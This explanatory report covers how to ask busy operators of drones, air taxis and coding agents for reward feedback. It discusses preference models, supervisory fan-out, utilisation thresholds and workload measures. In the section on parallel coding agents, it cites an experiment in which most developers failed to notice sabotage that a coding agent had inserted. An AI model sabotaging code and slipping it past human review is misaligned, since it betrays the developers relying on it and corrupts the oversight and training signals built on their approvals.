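# Collecting Reward Feedback from Operators Who Are Supervising Autonomous Systems

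## What is the operator asked for, and why ask someone who is busy?

Autonomous systems such as drones, air taxis and software agents can learn from human judgements of their behaviour. A person marks which of two flights went better, or shows a robot what it should have done, and training software adjusts the system to match. Reward feedback means any human signal used this way. The operators responsible for these systems while they run are often the people best placed to give it, but their attention is already committed.

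Suppose one operator supervises four survey drones that are mapping flood damage along a river. The second drone has just covered its block in parallel strips, and the third has covered a similar block in a widening spiral. The strips left fewer gaps, but the spiral reached a damaged bridge eleven minutes sooner. The planning software has no rule for weighing gaps against time, and the operator's judgement would improve its later plans. So a message could appear on the operator's screen: "Which of these search patterns was better?" Meanwhile, the first drone is nearing a power line and the fourth is low on battery.

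That message is a feedback question, a request for a judgement that the system will learn from. Today's flight does not depend on the answer, so the system can delay the question, send it to someone else, or never ask it. A late reply to a request for permission to land, by contrast, leaves a drone circling.

The arrangement is realistic, if not yet routine. *UAV/UAS Commercial Operations and Authorizations* (Stack, 2026) lists one pilot controlling several aircraft among the operations for which many US drone businesses need a waiver from federal aviation rules.

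The operator's job in the example is supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define as "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise automatically controlled". The operator chooses the area, the altitude and the order of the blocks, and the drones steer themselves. After that the operator mostly watches, diagnoses problems, and takes over if necessary. In standard descriptions of the job, the last step is for the operator to learn from experience. When the system asks for feedback, it is learning too, and the operator has to teach it during the shift.

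### Four kinds of feedback

The operator could help the drones learn in any of these ways:

- A score rates one piece of behaviour by itself. The operator gives the spiral search four out of five, or presses a button marked "good".
- A preference is a judgement that one of two or more behaviours is better. The operator picks the strips over the spiral.
- A correction states or demonstrates what the system should have done. The operator redraws the third drone's route so that it follows the river bank.
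- An intervention is the act of stopping, overriding or taking over from a system during the mission. The operator halts the first drone short of the power line.

*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback differently, listing evaluative feedback, advice about actions, preferences and demonstrations. Advice and demonstrations are both corrections when they respond to something the system has already done. Interventions differ in practice because the operator makes them anyway, to protect the mission, so the system doesn't have to ask for them. It is less clear what a system can safely learn from them.

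Scores seem to demand the least of an operator, but they have two known weaknesses. Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, point out that a system may act faster than a person can react. If a drone changes course several times a second and the operator presses "bad" a second and a half late, the software has to infer which change the operator disliked. Operators' standards also shift, because people judge a system against what they have come to expect of it, so a manoeuvre that earned "good" last month may earn "bad" today. Asking for a preference between two recorded clips avoids the timing problem, because the answer refers to those clips, but someone has to watch both.

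Waytowich and colleagues, from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities, also gave an early statement of the larger aim, which was for people to train machines "on-the-fly" for the task at hand without expert programming. Their Cycle-of-Learning follows the way a teacher hands over a skill. The system first imitates human demonstrations. It then performs the task while a person watches and takes over before anything goes badly wrong, and each takeover supplies further examples. Next, the person only evaluates the system's performance. Finally, the system practises by itself, and a reward model built during the earlier stages scores its performance.

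Waytowich and colleagues proposed this without running an experiment, and their first planned test involved a person and a small drone. They called the human a valuable but finite source of information and suggested several triggers for moving to the next stage: the system reaches a set level of performance, one kind of human data runs out, or the system's actions promise better results than the human's. The second trigger allows for the limits on how much people can give, but none of the triggers depends on what else the person is doing at that moment.

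### From preferences to a reward model

A reward model is a learned function, R, that assigns a number to any piece of behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. To fit R to a set of preferences, the software needs an assumption about how the numbers produce the answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for paired comparisons of all sorts:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R(A) − R(B))))

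The left side is the probability that the operator picks A. The right side depends only on the difference between the two rewards and on b, which measures how reliably the operator picks the better option. The probability is one half when the rewards are equal. It is also one half when b is zero, whatever the rewards are, because the operator is then answering at random. When b is large, the operator picks the better option almost every time.

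In the drone example, R might be a weighted sum of the area covered, the gaps left, the battery used and the time to the first find. To fit the weights, the software computes the probability that the current weights give to each choice the operator made, then adjusts them to make the whole set of choices as probable as possible. A choice that the model gave a probability of 0.2 changes the weights much more than one it gave 0.95, which hardly changes them. The planner can then search for routes with a high R, including routes that nobody has compared. A single choice between two patterns carries at most one bit of information, so a useful model needs many of them, which is why it matters how much of the operator's time and attention each question takes.

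The value of b also affects the reward that the software infers. If the strips really are better than the spiral by one unit of reward, an attentive operator with b = 2 would prefer them in about 88 of 100 comparisons. If pressure of work lowers b to 0.5, the operator would prefer them in only about 62. Software that still assumes b = 2 will infer from those 62 choices a reward difference of only a quarter of a unit, and the planner will give up the strips for a battery saving too small to justify the change.

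The answers alone are not enough to detect this mistake, because b and the reward difference enter the formula only as a product. Doubling every reward and halving b leaves every probability unchanged. Asking the operator to make the same comparison in a quiet period and again in a busy one would show the change in b, but would require more questions. The formula also covers only one kind of error, and no value of b can describe a systematic one, such as a hurried operator always clicking the left-hand picture.

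### Why not ask someone else?

The obvious alternative to asking operators is to ask offline annotators, who judge recordings after the mission and have no responsibility for it. They are probably the right choice for some questions.

One reason to ask the operator is that they may know things the recording doesn't show, such as that the wind rose over the spiral block halfway through, or that the client called to say the bridge came first. *On Interactive Machine Learning and the Potential of Cognitive Feedback* (Michael, Acklin and Scheuerman, 2020) makes a related argument for military image analysts. Defence work is short of labelled examples, partly because crowdsourcing is unavailable and the equipment keeps changing, and a classifier may have to adapt from one region to the next at the pace of the mission. The paper describes software that traces shorelines with an analyst's help.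 In three pictures of one lake, the shoreline was in roughly the same place, but in the fourth the water had receded. An analyst could see the new shoreline clearly, but the software had fitted too closely to the old position and put the line in the wrong place.

The analyst traces the lake by correcting the software's guesses, so the training data are a by-product of the job. For the drone operator, however, comparing search patterns is extra work that doesn't help finish the survey.

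Another reason to ask the operator is their authority. Choosing between a thorough search and a quick one is partly a choice about which risks to accept, and the operator answers for the result. US regulators have proposed a rule for longer-range drone flights that would make such responsibilities explicit. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, companies would have to employ operations supervisors for overall safety and flight coordinators to monitor individual flights. That supports asking a named, responsible person, but it doesn't settle whether the same person should shape what the software learns for every later mission. A company might reasonably want a second opinion on that.

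Some conditions are also hard to reproduce. A replay can show the drone's camera view, but it rarely captures the radio traffic, the failing link and the other three drones that made the operator prefer a simple, predictable pattern.

Asking annotators instead does not disrupt the mission. They can watch a clip twice, and they can compare far more clips than an operator could during a shift. Several of them can also answer the same question, which shows how much people disagree. Waytowich and colleagues note that evaluating behaviour requires only an understanding of the goal, not the skill to perform the task, so many people can serve as judges. Many questions also need little context. For example, anyone with the map can see that two strips overlapped. Retzlaff and colleagues place most teaching, including expert feedback, in a learning phase before deployment. Once a system is deployed,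 they want its explanations to be quick and unobtrusive so that they do not harm users' performance. Under that plan, asking a working operator a question needs special justification.

It seems sensible to ask annotators the questions that can be answered from the recording, and to ask the operator only about what the operator alone knew. Even those questions can wait until after landing, when the operator can look at the two patterns and will still remember some of the context.

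### Two requirements

Any scheme for asking operators questions has to meet two requirements. The survey mission should finish as completely, quickly and safely as it would have without the questions, and the answers should be about as reliable and unbiased as those the same operator would give with time to think.

It is easy to protect the mission or to get careful answers if the other goal doesn't matter. Software that never asks the operator anything leaves the mission undisturbed but learns nothing. Grounding all four drones for every question would produce careful answers but ruin the survey. The problem is harder to notice when an operator protects the mission by clicking whichever option is nearest, because the survey figures look fine and every question has an answer, but the reward model is learning from noise. A trial that measures only mission performance would miss this.

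The shoreline software shows how easily a study can overlook the operator's workload. Its designers tried to reduce the analyst's work by limiting each round to about two misplaced points, and the software placed 84% of points correctly without any earlier training data. As Michael and colleagues observe, the evaluation concentrated on how accurately the software placed points, and the study included no human-factors research on how much the rounds burdened the analyst.

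### The same problem in 2026

In July 2026 Wisk (2026), a Boeing subsidiary that is developing a pilotless air taxi, announced the results of a simulation with NASA. One supervisor on the ground managed three autonomous aircraft flying fixed routes between two airfields near San Francisco, amid conventional traffic, and spoke to air traffic controllers who used their existing procedures. The simulation ran for four days, the company told the aerospace reporter Paul Brinkmann, and sometimes gave a supervisor more than one emergency at once. The teams measured response times, situational awareness and workload, using two standard rating scales for workload. Wisk concluded that one person can manage three aircraft safely and efficiently. Its announcement gives no workload scores, so it doesn't show how much attention the supervisors had left for anything else.

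*Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that NASA is studying remote supervision as an answer to growing cargo demand, operating costs and a limited supply of pilots. The savings come from filling the supervisor's time, so if a supervisor has attention to spare, the economic argument is to add a fourth aircraft before adding feedback questions, at least until the number of aircraft reaches a limit. NASA researchers whose work Aerospace America reported in January think that going from four vehicles to ten would fundamentally change the task.

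The US Air Force faces a harder version of the problem, because its operators will also be flying. It plans to have fighter pilots direct uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft from the cockpit, beginning with the F-22. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that past proposals range from three to eight uncrewed aircraft for each crewed fighter. At a conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, spoke of a "massive cognitive load that is literally overwhelming the ability of our operators". He was describing operators in general and offered no measurements. He also warned, about the uncrewed aircraft, that the service risks "drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. Cropsey wants the trial and error to happen in simulators before anyone's life depends on it. Simulators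 would also be a natural place to collect pilots' preferences, as far as they can reproduce the conditions pilots would face.

Some software developers now also supervise several autonomous systems at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 developers at one research organisation who regularly run several AI coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. They missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed input, and lost track of which session was doing what. These developers were enthusiasts, and their habits are not yet the norm. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in April, and 69% reported using a single agent, 17% several specialised agents and 16% overlapping or coordinated ones.

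Long and colleagues then built a planning and monitoring tool and tested it with 16 developers. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate with the tool and supervised, on average, one more agent at peak. Neither their sense of control nor their sense of having redirected the agents successfully improved significantly. Keeping track of a system is evidently easier than judging its work, and reward feedback requires that judgment. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. If a company trained its agents on those developers' approvals, it would reward the sabotaged code.

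Most questions from coding agents are about the current task, so feedback questions would add to the questions operators already answer. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed had started running agents in parallel largely to fill the time they used to spend waiting for one agent to finish. That wait might otherwise have been the natural time to ask for feedback. One developer, who ran five or six things at a time, reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

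## How much attention does a supervising operator have to spare?

Researchers usually estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise from two durations. Interaction time (IT) is the time an operator needs to bring a vehicle back to acceptable performance, including the time to work out what is wrong. Neglect time (NT) is how long the vehicle then keeps performing acceptably without attention. During one vehicle's neglect time the operator can visit others. Researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can handle the fan-out, and the simplest estimate of it is:

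Fan-out = NT/IT + 1

The ratio counts the other vehicles, and the 1 adds back the vehicle itself.

Suppose each of the four survey drones needs 20 seconds of attention and then flies well for 120 seconds. The fan-out is 120/20 + 1 = 7, so the operator should handle four drones comfortably. In each 140-second cycle, the operator spends 4 × 20 = 80 seconds on the drones, a utilisation (fraction of time occupied) of 57%.

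Suppose the software adds an 8-second feedback question to every visit. Each visit then takes 28 seconds, the cycle lengthens to 148 seconds, and utilisation rises to 112/148 = 76%. With a question at every second visit, the average visit lasts 24 seconds and utilisation is 96/144 = 67%. These are high rates of questioning, about 97 and 50 questions an hour. One question per round of all four drones, or about 25 an hour, would raise utilisation to only 62%.

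The calculation assumes that a drone's 120 seconds begin after the operator answers. In practice, the drone would probably keep flying while the operator compared search patterns, because the answer doesn't affect today's flight. The cycle would then stay at 140 seconds, and utilisation would be 80% with a question at every visit and 69% with one at every second visit.

### Waiting drones

So far we have assumed that the drones need attention one at a time. In a real survey, some would need it at the same time. A gust along the river might push two drones off course at once, and the second would have to wait while the operator dealt with the first.

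Moving between drones also takes time. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme) measures this switching time separately. It includes getting oriented, choosing a vehicle and any time spent just monitoring. If each switch took the drone operator 5 seconds, utilisation would be 69% before any questions and 86% with a question at every visit. Crandall and colleagues consider average neglect and interaction times useful but too coarse to predict how a team will behave. Their model draws each duration from recorded data and simulates the whole mission.

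A simpler repair is to add waiting time (WT) to the fan-out formula, as Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, did:

Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the second kind of wait to lost situation awareness, meaning the operator no longer has an accurate picture of what is happening and what will happen next.

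A standard queueing model roughly estimates the first kind of wait in the survey example. It keeps the same average times but lets individual flights and visits vary randomly, and it assumes that the operator finishes each question before turning to the next drone.

| Feedback questions | Utilisation if drones take turns | Fan-out without waiting | Average wait in queue per cycle | Fan-out with that wait |
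|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 7.0 | 11 s | 4.9 |
| At every second visit | 67% | 6.0 | 16 s | 4.0 |
| At every visit | 76% | 5.3 | 21 s | 3.4 |

If the operator answers a question at every visit, the last estimate falls below the four drones the operator already has. It would fall less if the operator could drop a question whenever a drone needed help. But the table includes no time for problems the operator fails to notice.

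Unnoticed problems caused the most waiting when Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to attack air defences. Each flew two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. Vehicles waited an average of 264 seconds because of lost situation awareness, compared with 35 seconds in queues. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

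Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the operator's planning software. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the aircraft armed and fired their weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. So even operators who handled only exceptions had less spare capacity than the simple formula implies. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other work.

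*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes other experiments on management by exception, which had mixed results. In one, management by exception reduced operators' reported workload but left them with poorer situation awareness than either manual control or software that asked for their consent. In another, operators' reported workload rose with time pressure, although the researchers had expected this kind of automation to help.

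In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became fixated on improving the schedule, lost track of the aircraft and then faced long queues. The suggestions were optional, as feedback questions would be, but they still drew attention away from the mission.

The researchers identified lost situation awareness by counting the time when a vehicle needed help and the operator was doing nothing. Software that tracks only clicks would classify such an operator as free. If it sends a feedback question at the first idle moment, it may distract someone who has already missed a problem.

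### Where the 70% threshold comes from

Researchers often cite 70% utilisation as the point beyond which an operator's performance suffers. By that rule, the drone operator could just about answer a question at every second visit, but not at every visit.

In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, participants redirected cruise missiles in flight while messages arrived on their screens. Their performance fell significantly when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In earlier air traffic control simulations, which Schmidt published in 1978, the delay before controllers got to a task increased rapidly as the share of time they were busy rose from 65% to 75%.

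Queueing theory predicts this sort of rise wherever tasks arrive unpredictably and a person must do them one at a time, so the general pattern should apply to drone operators. In the simplest queue, with utilisation u, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a task, which is one task-length at 50% utilisation, 2.3 at 70%, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. But the curve has no sudden break at 70%, and how much waiting is acceptable depends on the mission. An operator can leave a drone circling for a minute after it finishes its block, but not while it is drifting towards a power line.

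Donmez, Nehme and Cummings also use a continuous relation rather than a single cut-off. Their model in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* relates an operator's utilisation to the time vehicles wait because of the operator's inattention, and they compared it with an experiment on 74 people.

The threshold also depends on what researchers count as busy. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, for example, counted the time operators spent using the controls and answering messages, but not the time they spent watching the screen. An operator with 60% utilisation on that measure is not idle for the other 40%, since watching is a large part of the job. A designer therefore can't take a 70% threshold from one study and apply it to another system's activity log.

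The number of vehicles one operator can supervise transfers even less well between systems. Chen and colleagues report that the missile operators could handle 16 missiles before their performance declined, and that air traffic controllers reached a similar limit at 17 aircraft. Researchers at Coventry University who studied the remote supervision of self-driving vehicles concluded that five were enough to keep one person efficient without overwhelming them. That study covered only monitoring, so an operator who also had to help the vehicles would presumably manage fewer.

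For a first design, 70% is a sensible warning level, but not all of the time below it is available for questions.

### What operators said after 16 search missions

Evidence from people supervising real robots is scarcer. Some of it comes from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence research competition in which teams of robots searched underground courses for objects such as ropes, backpacks and mannequins representing survivors. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied 16 missions based on the competition, using one top team's robots.

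The study analysed recordings of four cave missions, then ran 12 half-hour missions on an outdoor course. Two expert operators took turns supervising three or four ground robots on the course. In six missions the operator could direct the robots, and in the other six the robots chose their own routes. In all 12, the operator checked the robots' reports of objects before submitting them for a score.

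Checking a report is a lot like answering a feedback question, since the operator looks at a picture and a map position, makes a judgement and clicks. When operators were also directing the robots, they took an average of 103 seconds to start looking at a report, compared with 68 seconds when the robots ran by themselves. They then took another 101 seconds to submit it, compared with 31. They drove robots by joystick for only about two minutes per mission, so much of the delay probably came from watching and planning.

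Some of the difference may have other causes. The operators were not told to submit reports quickly, and they always did the directed mission first, so they knew the course better the second time. But they also rated the directed missions as significantly more mentally demanding, more hurried and more effortful. Feedback questions would have taken attention away from directing the teams. That work seems to have helped, since the teams found 90 of 96 objects with an operator directing them and 81 without.

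In interviews, one operator said that once you "grab the joystick, you can't do anything else", even if you have another problem on your mind. The other said that four robots was the limit for a half-hour mission on a course of that size, and that managing each one closely was impossible with four, five or six. Three were easier to watch, but even three were difficult on a harder course. The number of robots alone would therefore be a poor guide to when an operator has time for a question.

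Operators' attention could also lapse when they had little to do. After one mission in which the robots directed themselves, an operator admitted he had submitted several reports late because he had been "distracted by robots doing cool things".

These operators each had about 100 hours of experience, and safety observers followed the robots and could stop them in an emergency. One operator said this gave him one less thing to worry about. A lone operator would have less attention to spare. The team also had to limit how often the robots prompted operators for a judgement. The robots' detectors produced many false alarms, so for the competition final the engineers had each robot track the objects it had already detected and send the operator far fewer reports.

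### Long quiet periods

Some operators have too little to do. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, argued that the whole range of controllers' workload needs attention, from low to high. Some researchers also cite a lower limit of about 40% for utilisation. A feedback question might suit a quiet shift, since the operator has time to answer and the question provides a reason to look at the screen.

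In Hart's experiment at MIT, thirty people spent four hours supervising four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Hart made the vehicles slow, hid all but one target at the start, and had the software suggest a new plan only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The required tasks took up 1.9% of the four hours, or less than five minutes.

Participants were busy 11.4% of the time, because they created extra work for themselves by asking for new plans and adding search tasks that nobody had requested. The three groups were equally busy, even though the software prompted them at different rates. Participants still paid no attention to the mission 44% of the time, while they read, checked email or talked to one another. They gave it their full attention 34% of the time, and that share fell over the first three hours.

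Quiet conditions produced both better and worse scores than an earlier, busier experiment with the same software. The winner was focused on the screen 75% of the time. The runner-up spent much of two hours in a political argument but glanced back at the mission about 42 times an hour. Hart concluded that low workload doesn't necessarily harm performance. The experiment is weaker evidence about how performance changes as workload falls, because the three groups were meant to differ in utilisation but didn't.

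These results give some support to asking questions in quiet periods, when operators who would otherwise invent work could give useful answers instead. Some of the invented work did harm. Busier participants found and destroyed targets more successfully, but their vehicles tracked targets less well, apparently because the extra replanning disrupted the automatic schedule. Operators could compare two old search patterns without disrupting it.

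Hart's participants also answered occasional questions sent by text from a simulated command centre, such as how many targets they had found. The busier they were, the less accurate their answers (a correlation of about −0.5), although nobody's utilisation exceeded 18%. Those with more required work also answered more slowly. Hart suggests that the cause was boredom, not overload. These are only correlations, and participants largely chose how busy to be, but the results give some reason to doubt that an operator with little to do will answer carefully.

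In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested whether prompts could keep people engaged. Inspired by the runner-up's habit of looking back at the screen, they played chimes through headphones at a rate that rose and fell over four hours. Nine students each completed one session with the chimes and one without. The chimes did not significantly change performance or how participants divided their attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them.

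However, these students were unusually attentive, distracted only 12% of the time, so there was little distraction for the chimes to reduce. The least attentive student did look at the screen more when the chimes were frequent. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them, but his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first. It is therefore hard to conclude that the chimes improved his performance.

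A chime also requires no judgement, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback questions would help. A question about a drone in flight might bring a bored operator's attention back to the mission, whereas a pair of recorded clips could keep it on a flight that is already over. The chimes were a signal to pay attention, which confused several students because they were already watching. A feedback question would have a clearer purpose, but it could still distract an attentive operator from the drones.

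## How can a system tell how busy the operator is?

Software can save its questions for quiet moments only if its workload estimate is no more than a few seconds old. In the survey example, the operator starts a new visit to a drone every 35 seconds on average, so workload averaged over ten minutes would not show the busy spells or the gaps between them.

The software could ask the operator to rate their workload, give them a small extra task and see how well they do it, measure their physiological signals, or use records that the job already produces.

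| Measure | What it records | Time it needs | Burden on the operator | Other causes of a misleading reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Task Load Index | The operator's ratings on six scales | A whole task or a segment of one | Interrupts the work unless it comes afterwards | Memory of one bad moment |
| Secondary task | Speed or accuracy on a small extra task | About 10 s | Competes with the mission | Occupied hands or eyes |
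| Heart rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats | About 60 s | Chest strap or electrodes | Exercise, emotional stress |
| Pupil size | Pupil diameter, from a camera | A few seconds | Little | Changes in light |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | A few seconds | Electrode cap | Movement |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface, from infrared light | Several seconds, because blood flow lags behind brain activity | Headband or cap | Movement |
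| Job records | Open alerts, radio traffic, rate of inputs | Almost none | None | Silent thought looks like idleness |

### The NASA Task Load Index

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is probably the most widely used workload questionnaire. The operator rates a task on six scales:

- Mental demand is how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required.
- Physical demand is how much pushing, pulling, turning or other activity it required.
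- Temporal demand is how much time pressure the operator felt.
- Performance is how successful the operator thinks they were.
- Effort is how hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to perform that well.
- Frustration is how discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt.

Each scale is a line with 20 steps, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. The operator also compares the scales two at a time and chooses whichever contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times the operator chose it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is:

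Workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) / 15

Suppose the drone operator rates mental demand 80, temporal demand 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is 970/15, or about 65. A plain average of the six ratings would be about 48. Researchers use both versions, so scores from different studies may not be comparable. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a rating of 30 is a fairly good result. According to NASA's instructions, this order has confused some people.

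The questionnaire is too slow for software to use in deciding when to ask the operator something. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, considers it unsuitable during a task because answering it would substantially disrupt the work. It is more useful for checking a faster measure afterwards. In two simulations described in NASA's manual, people who rated their workload while watching a replay gave much the same ratings as they had during the task. A drone company could therefore replay a survey flight after landing, ask the operator to rate each segment, and compare the ratings with its software's estimates from the flight.

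### Which measures detect a ten-second load?

Verwey and Veltman, in *Detecting Short Periods of Elevated Workload*, compared nine techniques for measuring workload on a Dutch motorway. Twelve men drove an instrumented car while doing an extra visual or mental task for 10, 30 or 60 seconds at a time. In the visual task, they counted how often a set of lights formed an L. In the mental task, they kept separate counts of the letters A, B and C in a stream of spoken letters.

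| Technique | Shortest visual load it detected | Shortest mental load it detected |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary task: spotting symbols on a dashboard display | 10 s | 10 s |
| One rating of effort | 10 s | 10 s |
| Three ratings: time pressure, effort and stress | 10 s | 30 s |
| Skin conductance | None | 10 s, weakly |
| Steering frequency | 30 s | None reliably |
| Heart rate variability | 60 s | 60 s |
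| Average time between heartbeats | None | None |
| Driving speed | None | None |
| Eyeblinks | Not testable, because the lights made drivers move their eyes | None |

Heart rate variability is therefore a poor fit for the survey. The software would have to detect a single gap between visits to drones, but a 60-second window would cover nearly two visits and the gaps after them.

Even the 10-second results are a best case. Verwey and Veltman knew when each load began and ended, and they compared averages over all twelve drivers. Software would have to assess one operator at one moment, without being told when a load starts or ends. The drivers also rated each load after it ended, so the experiment shows that people can report a short burst of work afterwards, but those ratings couldn't have warned a system during the burst.

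The secondary task itself interfered with the drivers' other tasks. Despite repeated instructions to give it the lowest priority, drivers missed 8.4% of the L shapes while doing it, compared with 2.3% without it. They also made steering movements more often, about every 3.0 seconds instead of every 3.6. Asking operators to rate their workload while they work raises a similar problem, which the next section covers.

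A feedback question is itself a low-priority secondary task. If the operator usually answers in 8 seconds and the last answer took 25, the software has some evidence that the operator is busy, without a separate workload test. This evidence comes too late to avoid asking that question, but the software could use it to delay the next one.

### Why the measures disagree

Different measures of an operator's workload may not rise and fall together. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of 150 people who operated simulated unmanned vehicles while researchers recorded their brain activity, blood flow in the brain, heartbeats and eye movements. Several of the measures responded to harder tasks, but the researchers found separate factors, each tied to a single bodily system, and no general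 workload factor. They advised caution in assessing an individual operator's workload.

Workload measures sometimes move in opposite directions. Researchers usually read low heart rate variability as a sign of high workload, but *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) describes simulations in which harder tasks raised heart rate variability. Questionnaires don't reliably track performance either. In a set of demanding attention tasks, people who reported higher overall workload on the NASA-TLX did significantly worse in only four of ten comparisons. Among people operating simulated ground vehicles, the correlation between workload and accuracy was −0.23 for noticing changes on a display and −0.02 for detecting threats.

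Some of this is measurement error. Pupils also respond to light, and heart signals respond to exercise and stress. People differ in which signal responds most to mental work. A driver who is slow to press a button while rounding a bend may be thinking hard or may just have both hands on the wheel.

But better instruments probably wouldn't remove all the disagreement, because the measures reflect different things. A rating describes what the operator noticed and remembers. A secondary task tests how much spare capacity the operator has. Verwey and Veltman suggest that physiological signals reflect how much effort a person is putting in. An experienced operator may handle a heavy load with little extra effort, while an anxious one may put a lot of effort into a light load.

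Software that relies on one measure will make systematic mistakes. For example, it might treat small pupils as a sign that a drone operator is free. When the operator looks at a bright image of sunlit water to check whether a drone is drifting, their pupils shrink, and the software sends a question while they are busy. Adding a heart monitor might not help much, because the two sensors measure different things and an average of their readings has no obvious meaning.

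Matthews, De Winter and Hancock describe a practical approach, which is to judge a workload measure by whether it predicts an outcome that matters. For feedback questions, those outcomes are mission delays and careless answers. A company could send questions at random moments in a simulator and see which measures predict them, without having to settle what workload really is.

### What workload models learn, and whether it transfers

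Most recent systems feed several signals into a machine-learning model, which must be trained on examples labeled with the correct workload. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) examined how a person's "true" workload was labeled in 75 studies. In 41, the label came mainly from the difficulty of the task or the person's performance. In 21, it came from questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX, and the rest used fixed rules, automatic clustering or combinations of methods.

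Both common ways to label how busy an operator is have drawbacks. A questionnaire gives one label for a whole task, so a model can't learn from it which seconds were busy. A label based on difficulty assumes that everyone finds the hard setting equally hard. It also trains the model to infer the difficulty setting from the operator's body, when the task software already has that setting.

The models are also less accurate on new people. Average accuracy was 85.6% in the 44 studies that tested a model on the same people it had learned from, and 80.3% in the 13 that tested it on new people. Because the studies and their tasks differed, the five-point gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy one model would lose. More than half of the studies on new people reported accuracy below 80%, compared with about a quarter of the others. The best result on new people, 98.7%, came from ten men doing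 a simple memory task.

Changing the task can reduce accuracy more than changing the person. In one study that Das and colleagues describe, accuracy was 95% within one level of difficulty, 72% across levels and 54% across tasks. A model trained on routine mapping flights might therefore be of little use during a flood.

An accuracy of 80% could still be useful for timing questions. Suppose the drone operator is overloaded at 10 of every 100 moments, and the model is right 80% of the time in both states. It would block 8 of the 10 overloaded moments and 18 of the 90 others. Of the 74 moments left for questions, only 2 would be overloaded, or about 3% instead of 10%. Wrongly blocking a question does little harm, because the software can ask later. But the errors may not be spread evenly across operators. If one operator's body responds unusually, the model could be wrong about that person nearly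 every time.

### A complete loop in a simulator

Few researchers have used a workload estimate to change what a system does while someone is using it. Das and colleagues found that only 7 of the 75 studies had tested this with people. In one, eight licensed pilots flew in a virtual cockpit that adjusted its cues according to fNIRS readings. The pilots spent more time at a suitable workload than without the adjustments.

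Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, give a detailed account of another loop. They used a version of MATB-II, a NASA simulator in which one person does four jobs at once: keeping a target centred with a joystick, resetting lights and gauges, managing fuel tanks, and changing radio frequencies on request. The researchers put each job on its own screen, so that participants had to walk between them. The loop worked like this:

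1. A chest strap and a microphone recorded heartbeats, breathing, posture, speech and background noise.
2. Every 5 seconds, neural networks used the previous 30 seconds of data to estimate different kinds of workload, such as cognitive, physical and speech. The software added these up.
3. Another network used the last three estimates to predict the person's performance a minute ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1.
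4. If three estimates in a row indicated overload, or predicted performance fell below 0.70, the software took over the jobs that the person wasn't doing at that moment. It gave them back after three estimates of underload or a prediction above 0.85.
5. The software also changed how it communicated. If the person was talking or listening, it held back a spoken or sounded alert for 5 seconds, and then used only a visual one if they were still occupied. At busy times it let people answer radio requests by voice, which saved them a walk.

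Requiring three estimates in a row kept the automation from switching on and off constantly but also slowed the response. Heard and colleagues note that rapid switching could add to workload, because the operator has to keep checking who is doing what.

Eighteen people took part in the pilot study, ten without the adaptive software and eight with it. In the overloaded periods, average performance was 0.56 without the software and between 0.66 and 0.77 with it, depending on the version. People who used it also rated those periods less demanding, at 15.2 on a scale from 6 to 30, compared with 18.7 for people without it. But both groups averaged about 60 on the NASA-TLX at the end of the session, so even in this experiment the conclusion depended on the measure.

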